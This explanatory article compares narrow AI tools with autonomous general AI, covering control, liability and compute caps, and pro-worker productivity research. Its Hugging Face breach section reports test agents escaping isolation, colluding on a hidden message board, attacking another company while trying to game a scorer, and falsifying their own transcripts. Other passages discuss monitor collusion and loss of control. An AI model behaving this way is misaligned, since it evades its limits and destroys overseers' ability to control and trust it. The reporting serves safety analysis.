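# Narrow AI as an alternative to general autonomous systems: control and productivity in farming, manufacturing and education

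## What narrow, general and autonomous AI mean, and how productivity is measured

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is designed for one kind of task, such as recognising weeds in a camera image or forecasting rain. General AI can do many kinds of task with one underlying model. The best-known general systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from huge collections of text and can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Since late 2024, companies have also been selling "AI agents", which work through a task in several steps with little supervision. Many of these agents are language models with access to other software.

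Agents of this sort worry many safety researchers. Some of these researchers, along with some economists and development bodies, would prefer to focus on AI for particular uses. They argue that such AI is easier to keep under human control than general systems that act on their own. They also argue that it can deliver much of the economic benefit people hope to get from AI, so a society could have that benefit without building systems it might lose control of.

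The claims that people can control narrow AI and that it raises productivity need separate evidence. Control depends on how a system works and what it can access, while productivity is measured in harvests, factory output and test scores. A tool could easily meet one standard and fail the other. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay in which the physicist Anthony Aguirre asks governments to prevent the development of autonomous general AI that is smarter than people, makes both claims with qualifications. Its chapter on tools says that systems that are manageable "probably, in principle" can provide "almost" everything humanity wants. Other advocates start with the economics. Some economists want "pro-worker AI", which makes human skills more valuable, and the World Bank promotes "small AI", meaning affordable, task-specific tools that run on everyday devices.

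### Generality, autonomy and capability

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Capability is how well it does them; Aguirre calls this intelligence, and other writers call it performance. Autonomy is the degree to which the system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The three can vary separately. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme classifies systems by performance and generality, and grades autonomy on a third axis (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026).

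Four familiar systems show the combinations that matter:

- AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is highly capable and narrow, and has next to no autonomy. A biologist submits a sequence, receives a structure and decides what to do with it.
- A driverless car is narrow too, but it brakes, turns and changes lanes without asking anyone.
- A chatbot is general and mostly waits. It answers, and the person acts on the answer or ignores it.
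- A general agent may run on the same kind of model as the chatbot. Given access to a browser and a calendar, and told to arrange a trip, it searches, compares and books by itself.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems on autonomy, generality and "efficacy", using scales from 0 to 5. Efficacy is a system's power to affect its surroundings, which depends on its abilities and on whether it works in a simulation, through people, or directly in the physical world.

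| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chatbot) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (early general agent) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are judgements, and the two language models are old, so the third row probably understates what general agents can do. The last row matters more for the control claim because the system with the most autonomy and the most power to do physical damage is a narrow one. Narrowness therefore limits where a system can do harm, but does not necessarily limit how bad the harm is within that area. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly say that specialised agents may cause serious trouble in their own domain but are unlikely to affect several sectors at once.

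Products called "agents" vary in how much autonomy they have. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, and people apply the label both to programs that call one tool and to programs that pursue an objective over many steps. It is more useful to ask which decisions the software takes over. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels on this basis. At the first level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the output determines which of several prewritten paths the program follows. At the third, the model chooses a function and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as being in control.

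They argue that risk to people grows as users cede control, and that developers should stop short of the top level. They base this on research papers, product descriptions and news reports, which they sorted by the values at stake, such as safety, privacy and accuracy. The result is a reasoned ranking of risks, but it doesn't include a count of harms at each level. Risk grows with autonomy because a person may catch a factual mistake in a chatbot's answer, whereas a multi-step agent bases its next step on the same mistake.

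### Narrow models and narrow applications

A narrow model is an AI system that its developers trained for one kind of task and would have to rebuild for another. A general model can do many kinds of tasks without retraining. A narrow application is a product for one use, and it can be built on either kind of model. If the model is general, the developers restrict it through its instructions, the data it can access and the user interface.

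A camera that distinguishes maize from thistles usually runs on a narrow model, which cannot write an essay whatever instructions it is given. A mathematics tutor for schools may look just as specialised but run on a model that can write essays, software and much else, and has been instructed to stick to algebra.

The line between narrow and general models is blurred. The "Levels of AGI" table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the protein-prediction model AlphaFold as "superhuman narrow AI", and Aguirre also classifies it as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The classifications differ partly because they cover different versions of AlphaFold, and partly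 because there is no agreed standard for how different two tasks must be before a system that does both stops being narrow.

Aguirre offers a more practical test, based on whether people can predict the range of things a system will do. A narrow system such as a chess program may make moves that no one foresaw, but it will still only play chess. A general model can acquire abilities that its developers neither intended nor predicted, as GPT-4 did when it was trained to produce text.

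Commercial developers have a strong reason to build the second kind of narrow application. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), a blog post by a computer scientist who had worked on accounting software, illustrates it with invoices. A general model can read the vendor's name, the date and the total from the page. But the page does not show which account the firm should charge, because that depends on internal rules the vendor never knew. A model trained only on the firm's invoices would learn patterns but not what the words mean, and would fail easily. The post therefore recommends adding the firm's own knowledge to a general model and having an accountant handle the hard cases. This is one practitioner's opinion, unsupported by any measured comparison, but it describes a common way of building such products.

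The control claim depends on whether a system lacks an ability or has it behind a barrier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers can also change the barriers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, so an update that adds web access to a tutor could turn it into something closer to a general agent. But some barriers are much firmer than written instructions. If a general model inside a sorting machine can only trigger one of two chutes, it cannot use its knowledge of chemistry, and it may well be easier to control than a driverless car.

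A good result from a narrow model suggests that people can have that benefit without general AI. If the result comes from a tutor that runs on a general model, it suggests only that they can have the benefit without autonomous general agents, because somebody still had to build the general model.

### The control problem

The control problem is the difficulty of making sure that a capable AI system keeps acting as people intend, and that they can correct or stop it. Ordinary software rarely has this problem because programmers write out what it should do. AI developers instead adjust a very large set of numbers until the system scores well on its training tasks, and they cannot reliably tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Control differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for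 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that an aligned system stays controllable, but that good enough safeguards might also keep an unaligned one under control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI comes to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. People may give up control passively by handing over more and more decisions, or a system may actively undermine the measures meant to restrain it.

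Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to the active kind of loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean a low probability. Many of the experiments found warning signs, but in artificial settings, so the results may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the systems of its day lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Neither assessment covers the models of 2026, since Uuk and colleagues stop at mid-2025 and the report draws on evidence from before December 2025. The control claim is therefore largely an argument about where general agents are heading, with some experimental support.

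Narrow tools can also lead to a passive loss of control. A grower who stops walking the fields because an app has been right for three seasons has given up some control, and may be slow to notice when the app goes wrong. But the loss is limited to the farm, and the grower can switch the app off.

### Productivity and evidence of effect

Labour productivity is output divided by the hours people work to produce it. Output can be measured in tonnes or finished parts, but for a whole firm economists usually use value added, which is sales minus the cost of the materials and services the firm buys. A well-known weakness of this measure is that it rises whenever a firm replaces people with machines, even if the machines cost as much as the people did.

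Total factor productivity corrects for that by setting output against all inputs combined. A common version writes output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is the weight on capital, often about one third. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity. It rises when the same labour and capital produce more. Suppose a farm buys a robot, so that its capital grows by 20% and its hours fall by 10%, while the harvest stays the same. Labour productivity rises by 11%. Total factor productivity barely moves, because the extra capital offsets the saved labour.

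Researchers cannot tell from either measure what caused a change. The clearest way to find out is a randomised trial, in which they choose at random who gets the tool. With enough participants, the groups with and without it are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool. In farming and education, they often randomly assign whole villages or schools, because neighbours and classmates share what they learn. But a trial covers one setting for a limited time, sometimes with more training and support than an ordinary buyer would get.

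Factories rarely adopt AI at random, so studies of firms mostly compare adopters with non-adopters. A firm that buys AI may already have had better managers, more cash or faster-growing sales, and would have outperformed non-adopters anyway. Researchers try to remove this bias by matching similar firms, or by checking whether adopters improved more than non-adopters over the same years. But they can match firms only on characteristics they have recorded, and a new manager who arrives in the same year as the software can still distort the result.

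Results from education studies are also hard to compare because tests use different scales. Researchers therefore often report an effect size, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread of pupils' scores. If scores typically spread by 15 points and the pupils with the software average 3 points more, the effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. An effect of 0.2 on a test that closely follows the software's own exercises is weaker evidence than 0.2 on a national examination.

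Many AI studies measure only the time that one task takes. A workshop might make 100 cabinets a week with 400 hours of paid work, or 4 hours per cabinet, and spend 40 of those hours writing price quotations. If an AI tool halves the time spent on quotations, its seller can truthfully advertise a 50% time saving. The workshop's gain depends on what it does with the 20 hours freed.

| What happens to the 20 saved hours | Paid hours | Cabinets | Change in cabinets per hour |
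|---|---|---|---|
| All go into winning and making more orders | 400 | 105 | +5% |
| Staff spend 8 of them checking the tool's quotations | 400 | 103 | +3% |
| The only saw is already running at its limit | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| The saw is at its limit, and the owner cuts 20 hours | 380 | 100 | +5% |

Even in the first row, the gain is a tenth of the advertised figure because quotations took up only a tenth of the working time. In the last row, labour productivity rises just as much, but the workshop produces no more and its staff earn less. If the tool also costs as much each week as the 20 hours did, the owner spends as much as before to make the same 100 cabinets, so total factor productivity has not risen.

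## The safety argument: capable tools without general autonomy

Aguirre argues that an AI system becomes dangerous when it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable at once, and that people can probably manage systems that lack at least one of these properties. He would ban only systems that combine all three. Most other AI would stay on the market under rules that tighten as the risk grows.

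A system that is autonomous, general and highly capable can pursue an objective in almost any field, without waiting for approval, and more skilfully than the people who might want to stop it. Removing any one of these properties limits the danger. A narrow system can be autonomous and very capable, but the damage it does is confined to one field. A general and capable system that only answers questions can give dangerous answers, but a person still has to act on them. If a system is general and autonomous but weak, people have a fair chance of noticing its mistakes and correcting them.

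Aguirre expects such a system to have every incentive to improve itself, and he doubts that people can control something they cannot understand or predict. He also expects harm from systems that obey their owners. A few companies or governments would gain great power over everyone else, and a state might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. These dangers do not depend on losing control, so a reader who thinks engineers will solve the control problem could still accept much of his case.

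It is less clear where the danger begins. Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human intellectual tasks, on its own, at or above the level of top experts. A system could score fairly high on all three properties long before it met that definition. He also concedes in a note that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

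### What the proposal permits

| Properties the system has | Example | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous only | A bot that bids in auctions | Easiest exemption from strict liability |
| General only | A small language model | Easiest exemption from strict liability |
| Capable only | AlphaGo | Easiest exemption from strict liability |
| Autonomous and capable | A driverless car | Existing vehicle rules, no extra liability |
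| Autonomous and general | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Lower liability |
| General and capable | A powerful system that only answers questions | Lower liability, with great care near the boundary |
| All three | Full AGI (none existed in March 2025) | Strict liability, and no development without safety guarantees |

Aguirre's Tool AI includes general-purpose systems at about human level if people have guaranteed control over them, so a school tutor that runs on a chatbot's model could qualify. He says that companies building such tools should continue. He admits that some benefits, such as cures for diseases, would arrive later without AGI, and considers this a real drawback. But he argues that people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a mistake.

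In the essay, "guaranteed control" means that people must make the important decisions and that any autonomous part of the system must come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the expected time between failures. For AI, he hopes for mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut a program down. Programmers can prove such things today for short programs and simple properties. Since he also says that general models, as developers now make them, are unpredictable, the first guarantees would probably have to cover the software around a model and not the model itself.

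### How governments would enforce the limits

Aguirre's first two measures concern computing power, which AI developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Companies would have to report any model that used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments would then set hard caps, starting at 10^27 FLOP for all the computation behind a model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second for its speed. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the estimate Aguirre uses, so the cap on total computation is about 50 times higher. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, so the caps would not affect it.

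He thinks the caps are enforceable because so few companies make the hardware. One firm builds the machines that etch advanced chips, and another manufactures most of the chips. Chips could also have security features that confirm their location, restrict which other chips they connect to, or disable them unless a regulator renews their licence.

The other two measures apply the three-property test directly. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Liability would also be joint, so everyone responsible for the product would be answerable and would have to settle their shares among themselves. Ordinary, fault-based liability would apply instead if a developer showed that a system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough guarantees. Regulators would also require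 licences in tiers. In the lowest tier, a company would only have to notify them, while in the highest it would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before development began.

The caps are the measure most likely to wear out. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models followed the same trend, the computation needed after t years would be

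C(t) = C(0) ÷ 2.5^t

and a system that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 10^26 after two and a half years and 10^25 after five. Aguirre accepts that a cap would then not be useful for very long. A cap also cannot tell a tool from an agent, since the same model can serve as either. It could buy time, but the liability rules and licences would have to do the sorting, and both would rely on someone judging how autonomous, general and capable a system really is. For the highest level of AI he also needs the United States and China each to decide against building it, and then to agree on a way to check.

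### Bounded services and restricted agents

General ability does not have to belong to a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. When a client needs something new, a development service builds and tests another product. Developers can keep each released version unchanged, so the product in use need not keep learning or be able to alter itself.

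Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service could use deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to choose the right words, but its task ends when it returns the text and requires no plans about the future. Drexler therefore cares whether the task is bounded, and worries much less than Aguirre about broad knowledge as such. He applies the same reasoning to AI research, where separate systems could design algorithms, run benchmarks and lay out chips, and progress could be very fast without any general agent rebuilding itself. He concludes that such agents would add nothing of unique and substantial value.

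Drexler's model has not been very accurate as a prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observed that the leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents. The model can still be used as a design, and Aguirre cites it in support of systems made of several components whose work people can follow.

Bengio and colleagues list ways to make an agent less dangerous. Developers can limit its knowledge to one field, restrict its actions, and limit how far ahead it can plan. An irrigation controller that knew only about soil and weather, could only open valves, and planned one day at a time would be restricted in all three ways. Developers can also have a second AI check each action before the agent carries it out.

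According to the paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, means of acting in the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Generality is not one of the requirements, and the paper's proposed system, "Scientist AI", could answer questions about almost anything. One part would generate possible explanations of the data, and another would use them to calculate the probability of an answer. Ideally, each question would have one correct probability, leaving the system no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world.

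This is a research plan for a system that did not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, with laws and treaties as backup. They add that this guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards, so a narrow filter would not be enough for a powerful general agent.

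### Commercial pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if tools are safer, companies may not keep building them. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act, and people are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its software act will often beat one that doesn't. Software that can act will also usually give better answers, because it can choose what to look up, what to calculate and which experiments to run. A crop adviser that can order a soil test before it replies should outperform one that has only what the farmer typed in.

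In his report, Drexler grants that speed and quality will push companies and armies to hand over tactical decisions to AI. But he argues that they have little incentive to give up control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate advice before they follow it. Aguirre expects companies to pursue the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, because a system that can replace workers in every sector gives access to a large share of the world economy. Rather than rely on the market, he wants strict liability to make companies bear the risk.

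Branwen has been right about the direction of the industry. Drexler's distinction also offers less protection than it seems to, because a long series of small tactical decisions can add up to a strategy nobody would have approved. The objection shows that tools are unlikely to remain tools without rules, but not that tools are as dangerous as agents. It also shows that each company or country that follows the rules has to worry about those that don't.

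### Specialised systems that work together

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI systems that might seek power, raises a different problem. Several specialised systems can plan and act together as one general system, even if none could do so alone. A trading firm might connect a forecasting model, a program that writes emails, a purchasing system and a payment system, and let a scheduler decide which to use and when. Each part would pass a test for narrowness, but the combined system would have broad abilities and a good deal of autonomy.

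Aguirre accepts that the combined system can be general and highly capable, provided people can still monitor how its parts work together, even if the parts could communicate faster in a form nobody can read. This works only if regulators apply the three-property test to the connected system, because a regulator who licensed the four products one by one would miss the combination. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour among the questions that need further study.

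A related worry is that when developers use one AI system to check another, the two might collude against the people in charge. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, and he relies on competition and mutual checks between services. Until 2026 this dispute was mostly about hypothetical systems, but the breach described below provides some evidence.

### Misuse, and a definition that may assume too much

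A narrow model can also do exactly what a malicious user asks. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had used a model built to find medicines to propose highly toxic compounds instead. Within hours, its proposals included known chemical weapons. The team did this as a warning and made none of the compounds. The narrow model had little or no autonomy, because people chose its goal and would have had to carry out every later step.

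The three-property test works badly for such a model, which is high only in capability and would be among the systems with the easiest exemption. Aguirre addresses this with exceptions, saying that an expert system for virology should probably fall into a higher licence tier even if it is narrow and passive, and that governments should restrict the public release of powerful models because users can remove their safeguards. Drexler likewise warns that AI services could empower bad actors. These additions are sensible, but they depend on how dangerous a subject is, a fourth consideration unrelated to autonomy or generality.

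Another problem is that some definitions of tool AI include control. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, has defined tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Aguirre similarly calls it "a controllable tool for human use". Tool AI is then controllable by definition, but this isn't evidence that any particular product is controllable. A company could call its agent a tool to reassure people without showing that they can control it.

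The argument is still defensible if its supporters separate what a system is like from whether people can control it. Inspectors can at least try to establish whether a system is narrow, passive or weak by looking at what it does and what it can access. The claim that people can control it is then a prediction, which may turn out to be false. Aguirre's demand for guarantees is a step toward this separation because it makes the developer supply the evidence, but useful systems may fail the test.

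### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. They compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, then attacked Hugging Face and obtained limited private data.

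OpenAI also invited outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

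The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they had read a paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

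Autonomy was plainly essential to the break-in. The agents worked for days while no person approved their steps, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Capability was essential too, since the agents found previously unknown flaws. It is harder to judge how much generality mattered, because nobody has compared these agents with an autonomous system trained only for hacking. Such a system might have managed the break-in, since OpenAI had set a specialised task and all the damage was in computer security. But the agents also read a research paper, drew conclusions about the scorer, divided up the work and argued about tactics. Without those general abilities, they would have had no reason to go to Hugging Face.

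The missing safeguards mattered as much as any property of the model. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for customers. When it later tested the model with the instructions and surrounding software of its public chatbot, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings support the idea that a confined general model can be much safer than an unconfined one, although they come from the company itself and were made after the event. People also made mistakes. One internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI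 had missed several such signs.

METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, though they say such agents are often unreliable. The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. Such falsification makes it harder for people to supervise agents by reading logs.

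The breach counts against Drexler's optimism about collusion. Agents that were supposed to be separate pooled their discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. In early July OpenAI's repairs wiped out an earlier message board, and within days the agents had made another. But the agents were copies of a few similar models, and they shared a problem and a piece of infrastructure. Some refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. The case shows that designers cannot assume that similar agents will stay isolated, but it provides little evidence about whether a weed-detection model and a price forecaster would collude.

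OpenAI intended the main model behind the attack for internal research, not for release, so rules that apply only once a product goes on sale would not have covered it. Aguirre's licences would also cover development, and his liability rules would cover creating and operating a system. But this model was presumably still short of full AGI, so a regulator would have had to act while it was only approaching the boundary, where the proposal is least precise.

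### Zillow and Cruise

Narrow systems have also had expensive failures. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business that bought houses, did minor repairs and resold them, using a model to forecast prices. In 2021 it bought quickly and often paid more than it could expect to get back. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter alone, and in November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

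The price model could spend only what Zillow had set aside for houses. Every purchase needed a contract with a seller, and the losses appeared in quarterly accounts that managers and shareholders could see. The damage was large, but it fell mostly on the company and its employees, and the company could end it by no longer buying houses. The model's narrowness helped only indirectly. A general agent with the same budget and contract requirement might have lost a similar amount, while a narrow trading program with faster access to more money could have lost far more.

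On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her before stopping. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. If the car had needed a person's approval to move again, it would probably have stayed where it was and not made her injuries worse. Almost any human driver would have understood that someone might be under the car, which fits Aguirre's remark that driving looks like a narrow task but requires extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough.

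One vehicle's position and speed limited this harm. But the rest of the fleet ran the same software, so the error could have happened again elsewhere. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Outsiders could stop the fleet because it needed permits and its cars could not be hidden, but they depended on Cruise for information about what had happened.

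Cruise's car, a narrow system, caused more injury than the 700 agents did. The advantage of narrow systems is that their failures spread less far before someone stops them. Zillow's managers set limits in advance on what the model's forecasts could commit the company to, Cruise's engineers set limits on what the car could do, and neither system could change those limits. OpenAI's staff also set limits on their agents, but the agents obtained new access while running and used it to reach another company's systems.

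## Proposals to steer AI towards particular sectors

Aguirre would restrict the most dangerous systems and largely let companies decide what to build instead. Some economists, development bodies and governments want to influence that decision. They doubt that companies will supply enough useful tools for farms, factories and schools without help, so they propose public funding, purchasing and adoption targets. They care more about jobs and growth than about control, but their proposals test the economic half of the case for narrow AI, which requires identifying which tools would bring the benefits and who would pay for them.

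### Pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They define expertise as the know-how for a particular task. It earns a good wage only if people will pay for the result and few others have it. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while a controller needs years of training. In the United States, a crossing guard typically earns about $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000.

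Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories and illustrate most of them with an electrician's work.

| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Clearly pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Up or down | No, ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | No, ambiguous |
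| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A finger clip that measures blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for specialists | No, ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Computer networks and fibre optics in buildings | Up | Yes |

A tool that only makes electricians faster may not help them, because prices can fall. Suppose an electric cable stripper lets every electrician install twice as much cable in an hour. If competition then cuts the price per metre by 60%, an hour's work brings in 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as much as before, and wages will probably fall. If the price drops by only 30%, the hour brings in 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much. Nobody can tell from the tool alone which will happen.

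Expertise-levelling tools help some workers at the expense of others. With the finger clip, a medical technician can take a reading that used to require a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician's work becomes more valuable, but the specialists face new competition unless they can move to harder cases.

New tasks are different because nobody was doing them before. When builders began to install computer networks, electricians had to learn to plan and maintain them, and they could charge for this knowledge without taking work from anyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They think this steady supply of new work is the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero. But the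 new work doesn't always go to the people whose work was automated. After 1980 automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

These categories have little to do with whether a system is narrow or general. The paper describes two imaginary tools for repairing aircraft. One guides an untrained person through each step of a repair, so the airline no longer needs qualified mechanics. The other suggests tests and repairs to a qualified mechanic, who can then take on more difficult faults. The tools are equally narrow and people could fully control both, but the first would lower mechanics' pay.

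Similar technologies can have opposite effects. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant that coaches cleaners through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically similar, and say they cannot predict whether employers will also use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

### The electrician's assistant and the teacher's aid

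The Electrician's Assistant comes from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker. A technician enters photographs and other details of a faulty machine, and a large language model compares them with a database of earlier faults and suggests what to try next. It also drafts maintenance reports for engineers to check and correct, which reportedly halves the time they need to finish a report. The time saving is on one task, as with the faster price quotations in the cabinet workshop. Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on wages. They expect demand for electricians and engineers to grow, but say the tool could also let more people do the same work.

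The Teacher's AI-Aid would use pupils' answers to short weekly quizzes, along with images and other information from the classroom, to identify what each pupil finds difficult. It would then suggest how to group the class and what to teach each group, and the teacher could ignore the advice. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as pro-worker because teachers would take on more sophisticated tasks and need new expertise. They say in an endnote that the tool does not exist yet, although they present their examples as tools in use, at least as prototypes. They are helping to develop it and plan to test it first in a large Indian state, but it does not yet provide evidence of an effect on pupils or teachers.

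The electrician's tool is a narrow application built on a general model. Acemoglu and colleagues say that pro-worker AI is a way of using existing and emerging technology rather than a separate kind of technology. Their proposal is therefore compatible with continued work on general models, although they criticise the industry's fixation on AGI.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as an assistant to experts than as a replacement for them, because a system that works alone has to be almost flawless, while an assistant only has to improve on what the expert would do without it. This is a good argument for assistants today, but it will weaken as AI becomes more reliable. Assistance also doesn't always help. In research they cite, some pairings of people and AI did better than either alone, while others did worse.

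### Why companies might build too little of it

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why profit-seeking firms might not adopt pro-worker tools even when the tools would raise productivity. The most precise reason concerns pay. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on their knowledge. Suppose such workers receive $40 of every $100 of value the firm creates, and the owners receive $60. A machine would make the workers easier to replace but do the job slightly worse, so total value would fall to $95 and the workers' share to $25. The owners would then get $70, so they buy the machine even though it makes the firm less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium.

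Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. They sell what their customers ask for, and companies that are good at automation software tend to keep making it. Start-ups build products they can sell to the dominant firms. Many AI researchers also see AGI as their field's highest goal. Workers can add to the problem if they resist tools that would require them to learn new skills.

The argument about pay describes a real market failure, since the private gain comes with a loss to the economy. The broader claim that companies neglect pro-worker AI has much weaker support. Acemoglu and colleagues call it an informal assessment and acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that some of the problem may disappear as companies notice missed opportunities.

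The nine proposed policies start with health care and education, which accounted for about 18% and 6% of American national income in 2023. Both sectors depend on skilled people who make decisions about individual patients and pupils, and productivity in both has grown slowly. Governments have unusual power over these sectors because they pay for 43% of health spending and 92% of spending on schools. They could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, then buy tools that meet those goals. As a precedent, a 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of American hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that patients were better off.

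The other policies would apply across the economy. Governments would hire AI experts, fund research on how people and AI can work together, and award prizes to competing developers. They would tax hiring no more heavily than investment in software, enforce competition law, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and strengthen people's rights over work that developers use as training data. They would also loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse with good software could take on more tasks that only doctors may do now.

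### Gans's criticism

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself because it requires AI to increase both workers' capability and the value of that capability. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more workers the same capability should make that capability less valuable.

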